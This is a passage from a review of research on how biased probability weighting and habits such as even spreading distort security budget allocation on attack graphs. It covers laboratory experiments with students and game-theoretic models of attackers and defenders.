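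The argument fails for a rational defender, who sees lengths accurately and so sees no gain from averaging two equally good plans. In the branch graph, a rational defender can put the whole budget on one shared edge. A biased defender would instead split the budget evenly between the two edges, because they perceive a risk of 0.086 under the first plan and 0.031 under the even split, although the true risks are the same.

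Abdallah and colleagues proved that a biased defender will not spend only on the min-cut if the graph has baselines of 1 and a larger cut (another set of edges that breaks every path) that shares no edge with the min-cut.

The branch graph illustrates the idea of the proof. A defender with all 6 units on the last edge could move 0.02 of them to the start of the branches, 0.01 to each. With *α* at 0.5, the last edge would appear to get only 0.004 shorter, because it already has a lot of money on it. Each branch would appear to get 0.1 longer, because it had none. The move looks like a large improvement, but each path actually loses 0.02 and gains 0.01. For any *α* below 1, a small enough transfer will look worthwhile, because the apparent return per unit moved to an empty edge grows without limit as the transfer shrinks.

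The proof would also work if the second cut were the same size as the min-cut, but the size affects the true risk. If every path crosses each cut once, moving money to a larger cut spreads it over more edges, so each path loses more protection than it gains.

Spending outside the min-cut is often harmless. On a simple chain of edges, a biased defender spreads the budget evenly, which is as good as any other plan. In the earlier example with two routes of two edges each and a budget of 4, the biased defender spends 1 on each edge and achieves the lowest possible vulnerability, 0.14. Adding the cross-edge *a*-*b* doesn't change this, because defenders spend nothing on it, whatever their *α*. Probability weighting therefore can't explain why people sometimes put money on such an edge. Researchers attribute it to naive diversification, the habit of spreading a budget evenly over the available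 options.

Misjudging probabilities can cause harm when routes differ in length, even if they share no edges. Suppose one route to the target has five edges and another has two, every edge has a baseline of 1, and the budget is 7. A rational defender spends 3.5 on each route, leaving a vulnerability of 0.03. A defender with an *α* of 0.5 overestimates how much small sums spread over many edges protect a route, so spends only 2 on the long route and 5 on the short one. The two routes then look equally safe to this defender, but the attacker takes the long one and succeeds with probability 0.14. Woods, Abdallah and colleagues (2021) predict the same neglect of the longer route in *Network defense and behavioral biases*.

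### Edges or whole paths

These results all depend on the assumption that people misjudge each edge separately. Suppose instead that a defender multiplied the true probabilities along each path correctly and misjudged only the product. Because *w* is increasing, the most dangerous path would still look the most dangerous, and any plan that lowered the true risk would also lower the perceived risk. A defender with a single target would then choose exactly as a rational one does. In the branch graph, the defender would perceive the rational plan's risk of 0.0025 as 0.086 and the biased plan's 0.0067 as 0.107, and would therefore pick the rational plan.

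Weighting whole paths could still distort a defender's choice between several targets. To a defender with an *α* of 0.5, lowering one asset's risk from 1 to 0.9 looks like a fall of 0.28, but lowering another's from 0.5 to 0.4 looks like a fall of only 0.05. This could lead the defender to protect the wrong asset, but it would not lead anyone to waste money on the branches of a graph with one target.

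Woods and colleagues set the whole-path version aside because it gives *α* no interesting effect on spending. That is a good reason not to build an experiment around it, but it isn't evidence that people judge each edge's probability separately. They also mention that security managers use tools that report a separate breach probability for each component. A manager who reads these figures may well react to each one without multiplying them.

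Experiments with gambles give little support to the edge-by-edge assumption. Aydogan, Bleichrodt and Gao (2016), in *An experimental test of reduction invariance*, asked students how much money they would accept in place of various chances to win €200. Some gambles had one stage, and others had two stages that a player had to win to get the prize, much as an attacker has to get through two edges. Of the 78 students in the analysis, 47 (60%) valued the two-stage gambles about as highly as one-stage gambles with the same overall chance of winning. A model that weights the probability of the whole path would describe these students better than one that weights each edge separately.

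If people apply Prelec's function to each stage with an *α* below 1, as the model assumes, two-stage gambles should seem worse than their one-stage equivalents. For example, winning at 82% and then at 67% gives a 55% chance overall. With *α* at 0.5, a person who weights each stage separately would treat this as 0.34, while one who multiplies first would treat it as 0.46. But the students who did not multiply the probabilities overwhelmingly valued the two-stage gambles *more*, even though the group's answers to the one-stage gambles showed the usual pattern of taking risks at small probabilities and avoiding them at larger ones.

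The same experiment did support the form of Prelec's function. Aydogan and colleagues tested a condition that characterises it: if a two-stage gamble and a one-stage gamble are worth the same to someone, they should still be worth the same after all the probabilities are squared or cubed. The pooled data favoured this condition. The doubt is therefore about how people combine several probabilities, not about the curve for a single probability.

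Attack graphs may still differ from these gambles. Aydogan and colleagues cite another experiment in which people preferred one-stage gambles, as edge-by-edge weighting implies. They suggest that the two-stage gambles in that study were harder to work out. Multiplying probabilities along a path of five or six edges is harder than multiplying two percentages, and a defender has to do it for many paths. Edge-by-edge weighting is therefore more plausible on a large graph than on a small one, where the probability of the whole path is easy to calculate.

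### The attack's success or the defence's

Abdallah and colleagues apply *w* to the probability that an attack gets through an edge. Woods and colleagues apply it to the probability that the defence stops the attack there. The two approaches give different results because Prelec's curve is not symmetrical. Suppose an attack has a true chance of 0.5 of getting through an edge, and *α* is 0.5. The defender sees that chance as 0.43 under the first approach but 0.57 under the second, where the chance of stopping the attack is what looks like 0.43.

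Both versions lead the defender to spend on the branches. An undefended edge lets the attacker through with probability 1 and stops the attacker with probability 0. The curve is steep at both ends, so a small sum spent on such an edge looks unusually effective in either version. Woods and colleagues confirmed numerically that the main predictions of the attack version also hold in theirs, although theirs has no simple formula for the best plan.

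Predicted spending differs considerably depending on whether the defender weights the probability that the defence succeeds or the probability that the attack succeeds. One graph in the study has two branches and a single shared edge, and the defender has a budget of 24. The units of money are smaller here, so it takes 18.2 of them to reduce the probability of a successful attack on an edge to 0.37. A rational defender spends all 24 on the shared edge, leaving a true risk of 0.27. With *α* at 0.5, a defender who weights the defence's success spends 17.36 on the shared edge and 1.66 on each of the four branch edges, for a true risk of 0.32. One who weights the attack's success spends 12 on the shared edge and 3 on each branch edge, for a true risk of 0.37.

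An estimate of a person's *α* from their spending depends on whether they weight the probability that the defence succeeds or the probability that the attack succeeds. If someone puts 17.36 units on the shared edge, their *α* is 0.5 in the first case and about 0.7 in the second. Researchers therefore can't compare values of *α* from different studies without checking which probability was weighted in each.

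Woods and colleagues apply the weighting function to the probability of stopping an attack. They point out that, in the standard theories, people rank the possible outcomes and weight the probability of the better one. This fits their experiment, in which participants earned money for a successful defence. But prospect theory treats losses differently from gains, and in the version that Prelec uses, a person who faces one possible loss weights the probability of that loss. Abdallah and colleagues take "no successful attack" as the normal state, which makes a breach a loss, so it makes sense to weight the probability that an attack succeeds. A security manager whose job is to prevent breaches probably also sees a breach as a loss.

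### Why loss aversion drops out

When a defender only decides how to divide a fixed budget across an attack graph, loss aversion does not change the best division, because it multiplies every loss by the same factor. In Gordon and Loeb's model, the firm instead decides how much to spend by weighing expected losses against the money spent, so a factor that applied only to losses from breaches would lead it to spend more.

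Prospect theory also holds that each additional dollar of loss hurts less than the one before. With one target this makes no difference either, because there are only two outcomes and the defender wants to make the better one as likely as possible. With several targets it could matter. In the example of the two utilities, the defender faces a loss of 16 if a terminal unit is compromised and a loss of 5 if a control network is. If people felt losses in proportion to their square roots, the terminal unit would seem only 1.8 times as important as the control network instead of 3.2 times, and the defender might shift money towards the control network. Abdallah and colleagues conclude that the full version of prospect theory would not significantly change the defender's cost function, but their argument covers only loss aversion. An analyst could include this other effect by entering the losses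 as the defender feels them, without changing anything else in the model.

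## Laboratory tests with human defenders

Probability weighting comes from research on gambles, so the model of the biased defender needs to be tested on people defending a network. Company records are hard to use for this because firms keep their security spending secret, and outsiders can rarely tell how much protection a given sum bought. Woods and colleagues instead ran an experiment at Purdue University in which 91 students divided a small budget over five attack graphs. They found some support for probability weighting, and stronger evidence for two habits they had not expected: spreading the budget evenly, and preferring to stop an attack early or late on its path.

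### The defender's task

In each round, a student could place up to 24 whole units on the edges of a graph. Unused units did not carry over, and students left some unused in only 5 of 4,550 decisions. A table in the instructions gave the chance that any number of units on an edge would stop an attack there. After the student placed the units, the computer attacked along the weakest path, and the student found out whether the target had survived. Each student played ten rounds on each of the five graphs, which came in random order.

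The computerised attacker had access to the student's whole allocation and used the correct probabilities, which is the worst case that the models assume. Using a computer also kept other influences out of the results, because a student facing a human attacker might have acted out of spite or tried to guess how the attacker misjudged the odds.

A successful defence earned 1,500 points, or about $4.29, but only one randomly chosen round on each graph counted toward payment. Students earned $20.10 on average, including pay for two preliminary tasks, for about 45 minutes' work. The main results cover 87 students because a software error lost the decision times of four others.

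### What each network tests

The network called Red is the 24-unit graph from the previous section, with two branches of two edges each and a single shared edge into the target. One unit on an edge stops 5% of attacks on it, and all 24 stop 73%. The Orange network has the same layout and the same kind of protection curve, but each unit stops fewer attacks, so all 24 stop only 54%. A biased defender would be expected to move even more units to the branches on Orange than on Red.

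Yellow has the same layout but a different curve, (*x*/70)^0.4, on which the first units are especially effective. Here even a rational defender should put about two units on each branch edge. That allocation stops 74% of attacks, compared with 65% if all 24 units go on the shared edge. A biased defender should put slightly more on the branches.

Blue is the earlier graph with two routes and a useless cross-edge, used to detect habits other than probability weighting. Green has two separate routes, one with five edges and one with two, and is used to test whether people neglect the longer one.

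| Network | Spending of interest | Prediction for *α* = 1 | Prediction for *α* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Shared edge | 24 | 17.36 |
| Orange | Shared edge | 24 | 14.92 |
| Yellow | Shared edge | 15.64 | 12.68 |
| Blue | Cross-edge | 0 | 0 |
| Green | Longer route | 12 | 4.82 |

### Measuring α separately

The researchers measured each student's *α* before the spending task, using a separate task in which the student was the attacker. Each question showed two paths, with the chance of success marked on every edge, and the student chose which path to attack. If the researchers had instead inferred *α* from the student's spending, they would have counted any money on the branches as misjudged probability, whatever the real reason for it.

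In one example, the steps on the first path have probabilities of 0.42 and 0.41, which give an overall chance of 17%. Those on the second have probabilities of 0.06 and 1, which give 6%. A student with an *α* of 0.5 who weights each step separately sees the overall chances as 15% and 19% and so picks the worse path, as would anyone with an *α* below about 0.6. A program chose each question based on the earlier answers, which narrowed the estimate of *α* while allowing for occasional mistakes.

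This method works only if people judge each edge separately. A student who multiplies the probabilities along each path will always pick the better path and appear to have an *α* near 1, even if they misjudge probabilities badly. Woods and colleagues tried to prevent this by using awkward percentages and banning pens and calculators. But it isn't hard to see that 0.42 times 0.41 is well above 0.06, so the measured *α* probably reflects skill at arithmetic as well as perception of probabilities.

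A fifth of the students had an estimated *α* of at least 0.95, another fifth were between 0.90 and 0.95, and the lowest fifth were below 0.64. Students with a higher *α* also tended to answer more consistently (the correlation was 0.76, where 1 is a perfect match).

Woods and colleagues estimated *α* a second time, from choices between ordinary lotteries. The correlation between the two estimates was only 0.17, which could easily be chance. If *α* were a fixed trait, the estimates should have agreed much better across tasks. The researchers suggest that differences between the tasks, or cognitive ability, may help explain the mismatch.

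### How the students spent their units

On the Red network, 26% of students put their whole budget on the shared edge in every round, as a rational defender would, and 16% did so on Orange. On each of the three networks with a shared edge, about 40% of students spent less on it than even a very low *α* would explain.

That last figure depends partly on which probability people weight. Woods and colleagues assume that people weight the chance of stopping the attack, and spending on Red's shared edge then falls only to about 12 units as *α* approaches 0. If people instead weight the attack's chance of success, spending on that edge can fall to 8. This could explain the choices of some of these students, but not of those who spent less than 8.

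On Blue, about a third of the students never put anything on the useless cross-edge, while 46% put more than one unit there on average. The results on Green fit the theory least well. More than half of the students gave more units to the longer route, about 20% divided their units equally between the two routes, and 25% gave less to the longer route, as the theory predicts for a biased defender.

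Woods and colleagues then compared each student's spending with their measured *α*. The table shows the simple correlations and the results of a regression, which estimates the effect of *α* while holding other differences between students constant. A result is significant at the 5% level if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. For Green, the figures refer to spending on the longer route minus spending on the shorter one.

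| Network | Predicted effect of a higher *α* | Correlation with *α* | Effect of *α* in the regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | More on the shared edge | 0.26 (significant at 5%) | +15.9 (not significant) |
| Orange | More on the shared edge | 0.23 (significant at 5%) | +19.1 (significant at 10%) |
| Yellow | More on the shared edge | 0.07 (not significant) | +27.9 (significant at 1%) |
| Blue | None | −0.29 (significant at 1%) | −3.9 (not significant) |
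| Green | More on the longer route | −0.26 (significant at 5%) | −4.3 (significant at 5%) |

The correlations on Red and Orange fit the theory, but those on Blue and Green do not. The theory predicts no correlation on Blue and a positive one on Green.

A simpler explanation for all four significant correlations is that students with a low measured *α* spread their units more evenly. Spreading units more evenly puts fewer on the shared edge and more on both the cross-edge and the longer route, which has five of Green's seven edges. This makes sense if measured *α* partly reflects skill at arithmetic, because a student who can't work out the best plan may well split the units evenly.

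Another comparison partly supported the theory. Students with an *α* of at least 0.9 spent significantly less on the shared edge in Yellow than in Red or Orange, so they responded to the different curve. Students with a lower *α* made no such change, although the theory predicts a smaller but still clear drop for them. With *α* at 0.5, predicted spending falls from 17.36 units in Red to 12.68 in Yellow.

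### Even spreading, and stopping attacks early or late

Because probability weighting left so much unexplained, Woods and colleagues looked for other patterns with a cluster analysis, which groups people who behave alike. They clustered the students by each one's average allocation on all five networks. They used affinity propagation, a method that doesn't require the number of groups to be set in advance and represents each group by one real student. Of the ten groups it produced, two, containing about 17% of the students in total, behaved much as rational defenders would.

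The representative of another group divided the units almost equally among the edges. This is naive diversification, which Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler described in 2001 in a study of retirement savings plans. Dividing money evenly gives savers a mixture of assets, but spreading the budget over these edges brings no such benefit because they all protect the same target.

In the experiment, spreading units evenly across the edges gave the attacker a better chance of success than the best plan did. On Red, it puts 4.8 units on each edge, and the attacker succeeds 45% of the time, compared with 27% under the best plan. On Green, it gives about 17 units to the longer route and 7 to the shorter one. The attacker takes the shorter route and succeeds 69% of the time, compared with 52% under the best plan.

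Spreading money over every edge can do more harm on larger graphs. In *BASCPS*, Abdallah and colleagues simulated two defenders who judged probabilities correctly but put a minimum sum on every edge. The expected loss rose by a factor of up to 8 in a model of a local energy system, and by a factor of up to 826 in the industrial control system with two utilities. Misjudged probabilities alone raised the losses in these systems by factors of at most 3.3 and 3.6. The factor of 826 comes from the highest minimum they tried, so it is an extreme result rather than a typical one.

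The cluster analysis also showed different preferences about where to stop the attack. The representatives of two groups put more units on the edges near the attacker's starting point, and the representative of a third put more on the edges near the target. Woods and colleagues connect this to research on how people feel while they wait for an uncertain result. Someone who dreads waiting may want to stop the attack early, while someone who wants to put off bad news may prefer to stop it late.

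The experiment gave students little reason for either feeling, because they saw the final result at once and never watched the attack advance. They may have imagined it moving through the network. They may also have favoured early edges because an intruder in a real system can do damage along the way, but in the experiment only the target had any value. A student who favoured early edges lost protection on Red, Orange and Yellow, where the shared edge comes last.

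### Does α still matter once these habits are taken into account?

The researchers had not planned separate measures of these habits, so they built them from behaviour on the other networks. They measured naive diversification by the average number of units a student put on Blue's cross-edge, except when analysing Blue itself, where they used how evenly the student spread units on Green. They measured early or late stopping by the balance between the first and last edges on Blue and Green. The regression also controlled for how consistently students had answered in the attack task, and for their field of study, grades and time spent.

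With these controls, *α* was significant at the 1% level on Yellow and at the 10% level on Orange, but was not significant on Red. Its effect on Blue was no longer significant, as the theory predicts. On Green it was still significant in the wrong direction, and Woods and colleagues say they don't know why. They suggest that their measure of *α* may pick up only cognitive ability.

Naive diversification, by contrast, had a significant effect in the expected direction on all five networks. The preference for early stopping was significant at the 1% level on all three networks where it should matter.

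The strong result on Yellow is less convincing than its significance level suggests. The simple correlation was close to zero, so the effect appears only after controls are added, and one of those controls, the consistency of a student's answers, is closely related to *α*. The effect is also too big for the theory, which implies that a student whose *α* was 0.1 higher would spend about 0.6 more units on Yellow's shared edge, compared with about 2.8 in the regression.

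On the Red and Orange networks, the estimates are 1.6 and 1.9 units, close to the 1.3 and 1.8 that the theory implies, but they are too imprecise to rule out an effect of zero. These results are therefore consistent with probability weighting of about the expected strength, but do not establish it.

Researchers also cannot infer a person's bias from a single allocation. Suppose a student puts 16 units on Red's shared edge and 2 on each branch edge. Misjudged probabilities alone could produce this, but so could a milder misjudgement combined with some tendency to spread units evenly, or a stronger one combined with a preference for stopping attacks late.

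### A second experiment with 145 students

Abdallah and colleagues report a simpler experiment in *MORSHED*, which also proposes algorithms for correcting the bias. Each of 145 students again had 24 units and played ten rounds per network, but on only two networks. One, like Red, had a single critical edge that every attacker had to cross, and the other, like Blue, had a useless cross-edge. Students received $5 for taking part, plus $7.50 for each network on which they won a randomly chosen round.

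On the first network, 27% of the students put their whole budget on the critical edge. On the second, 29% put nothing on the cross-edge. The researchers conclude that the results support a model with both probability weighting and spreading.

The evidence for spreading is good because no value of *α* can explain spending on the cross-edge. The evidence for probability weighting is weaker than in the five-network experiment. Abdallah and colleagues infer *α* from how much students spent on the critical edge, where about 10 units corresponds to an *α* of 0.4. They report no separate measure of *α* to check this against, and they acknowledge that students who put between 5 and 10 units on the critical edge may simply have preferred to spread their budget.

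*BASCPS*, an earlier report on the same 145 students, adds that spreading can't explain why some students put fewer than 5 units on the critical edge, since an even split over five edges would put 4.8 there. Abdallah and colleagues assumed that these students followed another rule of thumb. Woods and colleagues later identified a preference for stopping attacks early, which would fit these low allocations because the critical edge was the last one before the target.

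Practice helped only a little. Average spending on the critical edge rose by about one unit over the ten rounds, and spending on the cross-edge fell only slightly. Students varied widely, with 32% improving, 41% showing no learning and 27% getting worse. Woods and colleagues also found some learning. On Orange, for instance, spending on the shared edge rose by about half a unit per round in their regression.

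The students' slow learning is not surprising, because each round gave them little information. On Red, the best plan stops 73% of attacks and an even split stops 55%. Over ten rounds, that means about seven successes rather than five or six, a difference that luck can easily hide. The plan predicted for an *α* of 0.5 is even harder to tell from the best one, because it stops 68% of attacks and would have lowered a student's expected earnings by only about 23 cents. Security managers have far more at stake, but serious attacks are rare, so managers may not learn any faster from experience.

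It is unclear whether any students took part in both experiments. Both used the same laboratory, with a budget of 24 units and ten rounds per network, and the research teams overlapped. The payments differed, which suggests separate sessions. One experiment had 145 students and the other 91, so at least 54 students in the larger one did not take part in the other. The share who put everything on the critical edge was nearly the same in both (27% and 26%), but this counts as a replication only if the samples were separate.

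### Would professionals do better?

All of these defenders were students, whereas the people who set real security budgets have training, experience and software. Woods and colleagues give three reasons to take the results seriously anyway. Professionals have to justify their decisions to colleagues, and may choose whatever looks reasonable to people who share the usual biases. Even a weak bias can be expensive when the losses are large. And professionals in other fields have seldom behaved more rationally than students in experiments. Guillaume Fréchette reviewed 13 studies that compared the two groups directly. Nine found no difference, and the professionals came closer to standard economic theory in only one.

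The review covers many occupations and tasks, so it provides little evidence about a problem that depends on multiplying probabilities. In the Purdue data, engineering students came closer to the best allocation on three of the five networks, which is some sign that technical training helps.

The most direct evidence on security staff comes from a group at Royal Holloway, University of London. *Experimental Elicitation of Risk Behaviour amongst Information Security Professionals* (Mersinas, Hartig and colleagues, 2015) used an online experiment and a survey to measure professionals' attitudes to risk. A follow-up, *Measuring Attitude* (Mersinas, Hartig and colleagues, 2016), gave professionals choices between risky lotteries and tested whether their choices changed when the same decision was presented as a gain, a loss or several separate losses.

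According to Woods and colleagues' summary of the group's 2016 journal article on this research, professionals calculate expected values better than students but still have systematic biases. The wording of a choice affects their decisions, and they avoid options whose probabilities are unknown (ambiguity aversion). *MORSHED* cites the same research for the stronger claim that professionals' perception of probabilities is as prone to bias as the general public's. But ambiguity aversion and sensitivity to wording differ from the misjudgement that *α* measures, and neither leads directly to spending on the wrong edges. If professionals calculate better, they may also make fewer of the mistakes that the students made through weak arithmetic.

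Experts in other kinds of risk also show both skill and bias. Bocconi University describes an experiment at an international conference of actuaries, whose job is to price uncertain losses. The actuaries were as wary of unknown probabilities as everyone else.

More recent studies of security practitioners examine how they judge risks rather than how they divide a budget. De Wit, Pieters and van Gelder (2022), in *Individual Preferences in Security Risk Decision Making*, asked professionals which features of a risk they prefer to consider when assessing it, and noted that such assessments usually rest on subjective judgement. *Bias and noise in security risk assessments, an empirical study* tests whether professionals' estimates of likelihood change with the amount of information they have, and whether they commit the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of thinking that two events together are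 more likely than one of them alone. On an attack graph, a defender who made this mistake could think an intruder more likely to complete a whole path than to get through one of its steps.

*Discovering Cognitive Biases in Cyber Attackers' Network Exploitation Activities* shows that researchers can measure the biases of professional red teamers from what they do during a realistic simulated intrusion. The same approach would suit defenders, since it relies on people's actions rather than their answers to questions about lotteries.

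None of these studies gave security staff an attack graph and a budget. Of the students' habits, spreading the budget evenly seems the most likely to carry over to professionals. It doesn't depend on misjudging probabilities, and it is easy to defend to colleagues because a manager who has spent something on every system can't be accused of ignoring the one that fails.

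## Attackers who choose among targets or adapt to the defence

In the student experiments, each network had a single target and the computer always attacked along the weakest path. Many defenders instead guard several assets of unequal value, and their attackers can choose among those assets, change course after a failure, or decide that an attack isn't worthwhile. These differences change the theory's predictions about biased defenders, who spread money too widely on an attack graph but can concentrate it too much when they guard separate assets.

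### Separate assets of unequal value

In work first presented in 2019 and included in his thesis, Abdallah considers a defender whose assets are unconnected. An attacker can reach each asset directly, and an attack succeeds with probability exp(−*x* − 1) if the defender spends *x* on that asset. The 1 represents existing protection, so an attack succeeds 37% of the time if the defender spends nothing more on the asset. The defender minimises the sum of the expected losses.

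With this curve, a little extra money on an asset reduces its expected loss at a rate equal to that expected loss. A rational defender therefore starts with the most valuable asset and spends on it alone until its expected loss has fallen to that of the next one. The defender then spends on both, keeping them level, until they reach the third, and so on. Engineers call this pattern water-filling. When the money runs out, any two assets that received some of it satisfy

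*x*₁ − *x*₂ = ln(*L*₁/*L*₂)

where *L*₁ and *L*₂ are the losses if they fall. The table shows Abdallah's example, with four assets and a budget of 10.

| Loss if the asset falls | Spending, *α* = 1 | Spending, *α* = 0.6 | Spending, *α* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.60 | 6.64 | 7.77 |
| 250 | 3.21 | 2.92 | 2.23 |
| 60 | 1.79 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| **True expected loss in total** | 14.8 | 25.2 | 37.7 |

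(The thesis gives total losses of 32.67 for *α* = 1 and 114.01 for *α* = 0.4, which do not follow from its own losses, budget and success curve. The pattern of spending is the same.)

The biased defender overprotects the most valuable asset because small probabilities look larger than they are. Under the rational plan, an attack on that asset succeeds with probability 0.0037, for an expected loss of 3.7. A defender with an *α* of 0.4 sees a probability of 0.14 and an expected loss of 136. To this defender, further spending seems to reduce expected losses at a rate of 19 per unit on the most valuable asset and 1.6 per unit on the fourth, although the true rate is 3.7 for both.

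Abdallah proved that a defender with a lower *α* never protects more assets than one with a higher *α*, provided that existing protection keeps every attack's chance of success at or below 1/*e*. Without that condition the result can reverse. If an attack on an undefended asset were certain to succeed, any biased defender would spend at least a little on every asset, including those a rational defender would ignore, because the weighting curve is steep near 1. The thesis also mentions a few security experiments in which people underestimated small probabilities, which corresponds to an *α* above 1. Such people would spread their money over more of these assets than a rational defender would.

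### When the attacker sees the defence first

Abdallah then replaces the separate attacks with a single attacker who strikes one of two sites. This is a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to a division of the budget and the attacker sees it before choosing a site. The attacker judges probabilities correctly and picks the site with the larger expected loss, so the defender tries to minimise the larger expected loss.

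If the budget allows, a rational defender makes the expected losses at the two sites equal, so the attacker has no reason to prefer either. With the exponential curve, this plan is the same as water-filling, so a rational defender invests the same way whether one attacker chooses between the sites or a separate attacker targets each.

A biased defender makes the two *perceived* losses equal and assumes that the attacker sees them the same way. Suppose that one site is worth 1 and the other 0.5, and that an attack on either succeeds with probability exp(−*x*), where *x* is the amount spent defending it. With a budget of 10, a rational defender spends 5.35 on the more valuable site and 4.65 on the other. With *α* at 0.5, the defender spends 6.53 and 3.47. The attacker then strikes the less valuable site, and the expected loss is 3.3 times the loss under the rational split. With *α* at 0.3,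 it is about 18 times the loss under the rational split.

Bias does no harm in this game if the sites are equally valuable, because misjudging two equal risks in the same way leaves them equal. Abdallah proved that when the values differ, the biased defender favours the more valuable site and the attacker gains by striking the other. This holds if the rational plan would keep the chance that an attack on the more valuable site succeeds below 1/*e*. He also proved an upper limit on the factor by which bias can multiply the loss, but the limit is loose, at about 44,000 in this example.

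### When both sides move at once

In the third version, neither side sees the other's plan. The attacker also has a budget and can divide it among several assets. If the defender spends *x* on an asset and the attacker spends *y*, the attack succeeds with probability

exp(−*x* − 1) × (1 − exp(−*y*))

so the attacker's effort also has diminishing returns. Abdallah proved that a pure Nash equilibrium exists under these conditions, and that there is only one if both sides rank the assets in the same order.

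If the assets are worth the same to both sides, a rational defender again follows the water-filling rule. This makes every asset equally attractive, so the attacker spends the same on each one that the defender protects. The table shows the equilibrium for Abdallah's example, in which each side has a budget of 10 and the attacker is always rational.

| Value of the asset | Defence, *α* = 1 | Attack | Defence, *α* = 0.2 | Attack |
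|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.91 | 2.50 | 7.41 | 0.00 |
| 200 | 3.30 | 2.50 | 2.59 | 3.22 |
| 40 | 1.70 | 2.50 | 0 | 4.20 |
| 8 | 0.09 | 2.50 | 0 | 2.59 |

The biased defender spends almost three quarters of the budget on an asset that the attacker leaves almost alone. The defender's true loss rises from 9.9 to 22.5. (Here too the thesis prints larger figures, 26.96 and 100.12, that do not match its inputs.)

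The attacker may also value the assets differently from the defender. An attacker who values them all equally puts more effort into those the defender values least, because they have the least protection.

### Attackers who change course

In all of these games the attacker chooses a plan once, but a real intruder can try one step, fail, and switch to another route. Tan, Chin and Ling (2026) model this in *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers*. Series-parallel graphs are built by repeatedly joining pieces end to end or side by side. The earlier graph with two branches between shared edges is series-parallel, but the graph with the cross-edge *a*-*b* is not.

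Each edge holds a control, such as a firewall or a login page. The attacker sees whether each attempt succeeds and can then try any control within reach. Repeated failures at a control may lower the chance of success there, and after a set number the control locks the attacker out. The defender divides a fixed total delay among the controls, which determines how long an attempt on each one takes but does not change the chances of success. Reaching the target after time *T* is worth exp(−*λT*) to the attacker, where *λ* measures impatience, and failing to reach it is worth nothing. Delay can also represent the risk of detection during an attempt.

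The number of possible attack plans is enormous, because a plan has to specify what to do after every sequence of successes and failures. Tan and colleagues proved that the attacker can nevertheless play optimally by giving each available control a score, called an index, and always trying the one with the highest. The index *g* is the sum of money that would just persuade the attacker to give up on that control. For a control that leads straight to the target, it satisfies

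*g* = *β*(*p* + (1 − *p*)*g*)

where *p* is the chance that the next attempt succeeds and *β* is the discount for the time it takes. The attempt either wins a prize of 1 or leaves the attacker free to take the money after all. For a control further from the target, the value of the position it opens up replaces the prize. A control's index does not depend on what has happened on parallel routes, which is why the attacker can calculate each one separately.

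One of their examples shows how much adaptation can matter. The attacker can take a slow route, A, which always works and takes 2.5 units of time, or start with step B, which takes 1 unit, also always works and opens up 20 further controls. Each of these controls allows one attempt, which takes 0.1 units and succeeds 10% of the time. With *λ* at 1, route A is worth exp(−2.5), or 0.082, while a path through B and one further control is worth only 0.033. An attacker who had to commit to one path would choose A. But the index of B is 0.18, compared with 0.08 for A, so an adaptive attacker starts with B and tries the 20 controls in turn. This plan is worth 0.177, more than twice as much as A.

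A defender who considers only the best single path would therefore protect the wrong place. Adding 0.5 units of delay to A would leave the adaptive attacker's expected payoff at 0.177, while adding the same delay to B would lower it to 0.107. In the earlier example, ten equally strong routes raised an intruder's overall chance of success far above the vulnerability in the worst-path model. The adaptive model accounts for this effect, and the defender can respond by slowing down the steps that open up many alternatives.

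To find the best division of delay, Tan and colleagues rely on the attacker's best payoff being a convex function of the delays. Their algorithm starts with equal delays and computes the attacker's best response. It then calculates how much a little more delay on each control would reduce the attacker's payoff, and moves delay towards the controls where the reduction is above average. After repeating this thousands of times, it averages the resulting divisions.

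Their algorithm computed the indices for every test network in under 15 seconds, whereas a standard solver failed to finish any of them in 15 minutes. Optimising the defence took about two to six hours on a single processor core for networks of 450 to 600 controls. Finding the best attack becomes NP-hard if some parts of the graph require the attacker to complete several parallel steps rather than any one of them, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case.

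### Attacks that cost more than they gain

In Park and Dagher (2025), *A Non-Zero-Sum Game Model for Optimal Cyber Defense Strategies*, the attacker strikes only if the target's value multiplied by the chance of success is at least the cost of the attack. In their illustrative figures, phishing has a 70% chance of success at a cost of 3 and breaking cryptography has a 20% chance at a cost of 10, so only phishing is profitable against a target worth 20.

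When this rule is added to the attack-graph model, enough defence stops attacks altogether. If a successful attack is worth *G* and an attempt costs *C*, the attacker stays away once the defender has put more than ln(*G*/*C*) units on every path, assuming baselines of 1. Bias can then determine whether an attack occurs. In the earlier graph with two branches and a budget of 6, an attacker faces 6 units of defence from the rational defender and 5 from the biased one. An attacker for whom *G* is between 148 and 403 times *C* would therefore attack only the biased defender.

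Park and Dagher's own game has a simpler layout, with one entry point and several targets. The attacker picks one target, and the defender picks one to guard with a honeypot, a decoy that traps intruders. Any predictable choice would help the other side, so both choose at random in equilibrium. With targets worth 30 and 20, the defender guarded the more valuable one 57% of the time on average, but the attacker chose the less valuable one 58% of the time. This is because each side must choose with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between the targets. If both targets are equally easy to break into, the defender is indifferent only when the attacker chooses the less valuable one 1.5 times as often as the other.

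Deterrence may cost more than it is worth. Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, extend Gordon and Loeb's model to include an attacker who also chooses how much to spend. They define the "Price of Deterrence" as the defence spending above which a rational attacker does nothing, which depends on the system's initial vulnerability. They also prove that the attacker never spends more than 1/*e* of the effort that the potential gain could justify, a counterpart to Gordon and Loeb's 37% bound.

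Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, separate two kinds of defence. The defender of an AI system can pay to find weaknesses before attackers do, at a rate *m*, and to repair the system after a break-in, at a rate *μ*. The attacker sees both rates and then chooses a search effort *a*, which has an expected payoff of

(*v*/*μ*) × *ra*/(*ra* + *m*) − *ca*

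Here *v* is the value of each unit of time inside the system, *r* is how productive the search is, and *c* is its cost. The first fraction is the value of a break-in, which lasts 1/*μ* on average, and the second is the chance of finding the weakness before the defender does. The first bit of effort is worthwhile only if *vr*/(*μm*) exceeds *c*, so the defender deters the attack by making *m* × *μ* at least *vr*/*c*, and fast repair can make up for slow discovery.

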